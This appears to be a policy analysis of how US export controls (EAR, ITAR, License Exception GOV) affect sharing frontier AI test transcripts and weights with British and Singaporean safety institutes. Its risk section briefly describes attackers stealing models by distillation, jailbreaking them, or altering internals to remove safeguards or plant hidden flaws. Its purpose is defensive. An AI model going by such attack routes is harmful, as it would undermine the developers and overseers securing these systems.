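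License Exception GOV doesn't exclude pathogens. One of its exclusions uses a list of items from another license exception, Strategic Trade Authorization, but that list covers firearms and similar goods. The eCFR text shows that the pathogens are in a different paragraph of Strategic Trade Authorization, which GOV doesn't refer to. A developer could therefore probably send the pathogen method to Singapore's institute without a license. AISI could forward it on the same basis, because GOV covers reexports.

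Read literally, paragraph (c) also covers information on producing ricin, and could remove the license requirement that otherwise applies even to sharing this information with Britain. That would be surprising for a toxin covered by the Chemical Weapons Convention. But paragraph (c) lacks paragraph (b)'s express exclusion of chemical and biological items, which supports the literal reading. A developer should ask BIS before relying on it.

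#### Sharing through the US government

Under paragraph (b), a US agency such as CAISI can send items abroad to carry out a US government program with a foreign government, if the program is authorized by law and under the President's control. The paragraph has no list of approved countries, so it could cover Kenya's institute as well as AISI, and it doesn't exclude biological items.

The clause doesn't apply when an agency acts as a "transmittal agent" for a private party, so CAISI couldn't use it just to forward a developer's files. CAISI would have to be running a real joint test, as it did with AISI in 2024.

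A developer can also export directly in support of such a program, but under stricter conditions. It needs a contract with the US agency and a written authorization that names the items and recipients, and it can't send anything that BIS controls for chemical or biological weapons reasons. Another clause covers items that an exporter sends at the written request of the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense. On its face, this clause would let the Energy Department have a transcript sent to AISI in London within a day if it wanted AISI's opinion.

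#### How dependable the exception is

The eCFR's *§ 740.2 Restrictions on all License Exceptions* lets BIS suspend or revoke any license exception without notice to protect national security or foreign policy. If BIS put frontier models in its temporary 0Y521 category, as Mayer Brown suggested, the same section would prevent foreign governments from using paragraph (c) unless BIS wrote a special exception. CAISI could still share a model with them as part of a joint program.

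### Multiyear licenses and advisory opinions

The multiyear licenses that Bloomfield and colleagues describe can cover repeated transfers to named recipients, but the developer has to describe the information carefully. A license for one model's test records would be of little use for the next model. A license for information on producing listed pathogens and toxins that arises during AI safety tests could cover every model the developer tests before the license expires, but it would not cover an unexpected answer about uranium enrichment. A license that named only AISI would not let the developer send the same transcript to Singapore.

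A multiyear license also gives limited protection against a new "is informed" letter, which could impose a requirement that the old license doesn't cover.

A company can ask BIS for an advisory opinion on how it interprets the rules, though the opinion doesn't permit anything they forbid. A developer could ask whether Singapore's institute counts as a government agency, or whether GOV covers ricin. BIS might say no, however, and the developer would then find it hard to claim that it hadn't known it needed a license.

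### Arrangements meant to avoid an export

#### Remote access

The usual arrangement already keeps the weights in the United States and lets foreign testers query the model. This probably isn't an export of the model. How much it weakens the test depends on what the testers can see.

With "black-box" access, testers see only the model's answers. Hurel and colleagues think this is enough for basic assurance and finding some vulnerabilities. But testers can try only a limited number of prompts, and their choice can bias the result. They can also misjudge what caused an answer because they know little about how the developer built the model.

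"Grey-box" access adds the probability the model gave to each possible next word, for example, or the ability to fine-tune the model. This can help testers bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. A developer can provide much of this access remotely, and can also analyse the model's internal activations on its own servers and send testers the results. Working remotely therefore limits the test fairly little, but the developer controls which tools the testers get and can cut off their access at any time.

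#### Scores and summaries

Sending only scores and a general description avoids most export-control problems, but it weakens the test the most because the institute can't check how the developer prompted the model or graded its answers.

For example, a developer might report that its model gave workable advice in 12 of 40 attempts, or 30%. If its graders had wrongly marked six workable answers as failures, the true figure would be 18 of 40, or 45%. An institute that received only the total could not find the mistake.

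As a partial remedy, the foreign institute could write the questions itself and have the developer run them. CAISI could also read a random sample of the transcripts in the United States and tell the foreign institute how often it disagreed with the grading. That would work only if the foreign institute trusted CAISI's judgement.

#### Secure hardware

A developer could instead send encrypted weights to a computer at AISI and prevent AISI's staff from reading them. The computer would need a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware whose contents even the machine's owner can't normally inspect. The process would go roughly like this:

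1. The developer encrypts the weights in the United States and sends the file to London.
2. The protected hardware proves cryptographically that it is running software the developer has approved.
3. The developer releases the decryption key to the hardware, but not to AISI's staff.
4. The hardware decrypts the weights, runs the tests, and lets out only the permitted results.

Hurel and colleagues list such hardware among their recommended controls against model theft. Whether it also avoids an export depends on the encryption provision in BIS's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*. Under paragraph (a)(5), sending, taking or storing technology or software is not an export if it meets four conditions:

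- It is unclassified.
- The sender secures it with end-to-end encryption.
- The encryption meets a federal standard called FIPS 140-2, or its successor, or is at least as effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo.

End-to-end encryption here means that the data stays encrypted from the sender to the intended recipient, and that no third party gets the means to decrypt it. Someone who can access only the encrypted file hasn't received the technology. ITAR has a very similar provision, which JD Supra sets out alongside the EAR's.

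The provision covers sending encrypted weights to London and storing them there, but it doesn't mention running them. Running the model requires decrypting the weights, which puts a usable copy inside a machine in Britain.

Sending an item out of the United States is an export even if nobody looks at it when it arrives, so it wouldn't help the developer to argue that nothing has been released because no foreign person ever sees this copy. The sender and recipient can be the same person, so the developer could also say that it was only sending the weights to itself. This helps explain why the encrypted transfer isn't an export, but it doesn't extend the provision to what happens after decryption. BIS doesn't seem to have ruled on this, and a cautious developer should assume that running the weights in London is an export.

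This makes little difference for an ordinary model, because the developer probably needs no license to send its weights to Britain or Singapore, encrypted or not. It would matter if BIS put weights back on the control list. For now, secure hardware is mainly useful for preventing theft.

Secure hardware could let testers examine a model more closely than queries do, but only through software the developer had approved. If a tester thought of a new experiment during testing, the developer would have to approve the new code before the hardware would run it.

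| Arrangement | Export position | Cost to the test |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access to a model in the United States | Probably no export of the model, though some answers may be controlled | Depends on which tools the developer provides |
| Scores and summaries only | Very little that could be controlled | No check on prompting or grading |
| Encrypted weights stored abroad | Not an export if the four conditions are met | No test is possible until someone decrypts them |
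| Weights run in secure hardware abroad | Probably an export | Only experiments that the approved software allows |

### Proposals for new routes

#### OpenAI's request

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Christopher Lehane (2025), wrote to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. He asked the office to have BIS and the State Department either issue general authorizations for exports and deemed exports related to AI safety work or confirm that companies didn't need authorization. The authorizations would cover chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and "other sensitive domains".

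A general authorization would change the rules for everyone who met its terms. A confirmation would be quicker to issue, but it would work only where the existing rules could reasonably be read as allowing the sharing. For example, the State Department would find it hard to say that an accurate explanation of how to make a military biological agent wasn't technical data just because a model wrote it during a test.

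In its letter, OpenAI asked that companies be allowed to work with "vetted personnel" without a lengthy application. The letter doesn't specify who would vet them, which countries they could come from, or how they would have to protect what they received, and it doesn't mention foreign government institutes. It was a short request rather than a draft regulation, but the agencies would have to settle these points before granting it.

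#### Guidance and a safe harbor

In a more detailed proposal, Bloomfield and colleagues call for both agencies to publish guidance on which licenses and exceptions suit biological safety tests, and to promise quick decisions within a fixed time. They also want BIS to confirm that Americans who take part in genuine tests don't need a license under its separate rule on helping with weapons.

They also propose a safe harbor, made up of a new license exception under the EAR and a matching exemption under ITAR. Approved organisations could then work with foreign specialists without a license for each case. The conditions might include:

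- limiting the exemption to people from specified low-risk countries
- screening staff and following biosecurity protocols
- keeping test records for the US government to review
- accepting periodic audits

They would like the agencies to deal with chemical, radiological and nuclear tests at the same time.

Under the EAR, the countries that would gain most are those outside the Australia Group, but officials might leave many of them off the list of low-risk countries. Britain would surely be on the list, but the EAR already require no license to send it most pathogen information. The ITAR exemption would be much more valuable to AISI, because the State Department currently has to approve any release of military biological information to it.

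The conditions seem designed for American developers and their contractors, so they would need some changes for a foreign government. Britain might accept a security review of AISI, but would be less likely to let American auditors inspect all of AISI's files.

#### Guarantees between governments

An agreement between governments could deal more directly with the problems Britain had in 2026. The United States could promise not to ask developers to withhold models from AISI, or at least promise to finish its own tests early enough to leave AISI a fixed period before launch. It could also agree to exempt named institutes from emergency orders, much as the June 26 annex did for approved American organisations.

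Such an agreement wouldn't by itself change the EAR or ITAR. BIS would have to write the exemption into its regulations or its letters, and the State Department would have to do the same for military information. But the agreement could provide the basis for a joint testing program under License Exception GOV. Neither government has published any written guarantee that Britain may have received in October 2026.

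#### What has happened since

There is no sign that BIS or the State Department has granted OpenAI's request or adopted the safe harbor. BIS sent the White House a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" for review in February 2026 and withdrew it two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). According to the official summary, BIS would rescind parts of the AI Diffusion Rule and later create a more streamlined way to export American AI securely. The summary didn't mention safety tests.

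The rule BIS finally issued in November was mainly about chips. The Remote Access Security Act, which is still before Congress, has no exemption for safety testing.

### The case against broad exemptions

An exemption for safety testing would put dangerous information, and perhaps model weights, on more computers. Hurel and colleagues describe in some detail what could go wrong in a paper for RUSI. They held three workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts to rate the risks of giving outside evaluators different kinds of access.

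They found some risk in every kind. Letting evaluators read a model's internals carries a high risk of theft and accidental exposure. Letting them change the internals is the most dangerous overall, because an attacker who got in could remove safeguards or plant a hidden flaw. Ordinary queries are among the safer kinds, but they carry a medium risk of theft through distillation and a high risk of jailbreaks. Test data and results are also fairly safe overall, but they carry a high risk of accidental exposure, which matters for export control.

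All of these risks grow when passwords are stolen or accounts stay open after a test ends. In August 2025, Google reported that attackers had used a trusted outside chatbot's stolen access tokens to take large amounts of data from companies that used Salesforce. Hurel and colleagues also mention a contractor that left guidance for fine-tuning Anthropic's models in an open folder, although nobody found evidence of malicious use.

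The paper is about private evaluators, so these findings apply to AISI only by analogy. The paper describes its ratings as indicative, and none of its main examples is a theft from a national testing institute. A government laboratory may have better security than a small company, but it is also a more attractive target for foreign spies.

The paper argues against a blanket restriction. It recommends controls such as screening staff, logging sessions, closing accounts automatically and checking an evaluator's security before giving it access. BIS could make most of these conditions of an exemption. The paper also suggests a contractual duty to destroy data, which fits badly with Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal that evaluators keep records for the government. The developer could solve this by keeping the only full copy in the United States.

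Diversion is a more serious objection to OpenAI's broad wording than to an exemption for government institutes. A front company could call itself a safety tester, hire a few real experts and ask for the information a weapons program needs. Posing as part of the British government would be much harder. A genuine institute can still pass material to contractors or partners, so even a narrow exemption should limit onward sharing.

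Some officials might also worry about losing leverage. The Australia Group rules reward countries for adopting effective export controls, and an exemption open to everyone would weaken that incentive. License requirements also let the United States insist on good security before it shares anything. The worry about leverage is a decent argument against a permanent guarantee but a weak one against a new license exception, because BIS can revoke an exception without notice. A foreign institute therefore couldn't depend on an exception for long.

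### A two-week test in London and in Singapore

To compare the proposals, imagine that AISI and Singapore's institute each have 14 days to test an unreleased, helpful-only model on a server in the United States. On day 4 the model gives an accurate, unpublished method for producing a listed pathogen. On day 9 it explains how to modify an agent for military use, which brings the answer under ITAR.

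Under today's rules, the developer needs no license to let AISI see the first answer, and it can probably rely on GOV to let Singapore see it. It needs State Department approval before either institute sees the second answer. If it applied on day 9, the test would very likely be over before the reply came. Because the model could give such an answer at any time, the developer should have approval before day 1, or a filter that holds back military information.

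| Route or proposal | AISI | Singapore's institute |
|---|---|---|
| License Exception GOV | Not needed for the pathogen answer; doesn't cover the military one | Probably covers the pathogen answer; doesn't cover the military one |
| Multiyear licenses, obtained in advance | Could cover everything that needs approval | Could cover both answers, if officials approve the institute |
| OpenAI's general authorization | Would cover both answers if AISI's staff count as vetted | The same, if officials accept Singaporean staff |
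| Guidance and faster decisions | Little change for the pathogen answer; approval still needed for the military one | Could confirm that GOV applies; approval still needed for the military answer |
| Safe harbor | Would probably cover the military answer | Depends on whether Singapore is on the low-risk list |
| Agreement between governments | Could protect access to the model; wouldn't itself authorize the military answer | No help without an agreement of its own |

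Decisions would have to be very quick to help when something unexpected comes up during a test. Even a guaranteed turnaround of five working days would use up half of a two-week test. Guidance issued beforehand would be more useful, since it could persuade nervous lawyers to use the routes that already exist.

For AISI, the most practical step now is to have the developer get a multiyear State Department authorization before the next model is ready. The best reform is probably a safe harbor limited to named government institutes with good security. It would cover the military answer without covering everyone who claimed to be a tester. Singapore would benefit only if officials put its institute on the list, and they might reasonably ask for stronger security commitments first.

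None of these routes would reliably allow a test to continue under another order like the one in June 2026. That order was based partly on a section of the EAR that rules out GOV's provision for cooperating governments. BIS would have to exempt the institutes in the new order itself.
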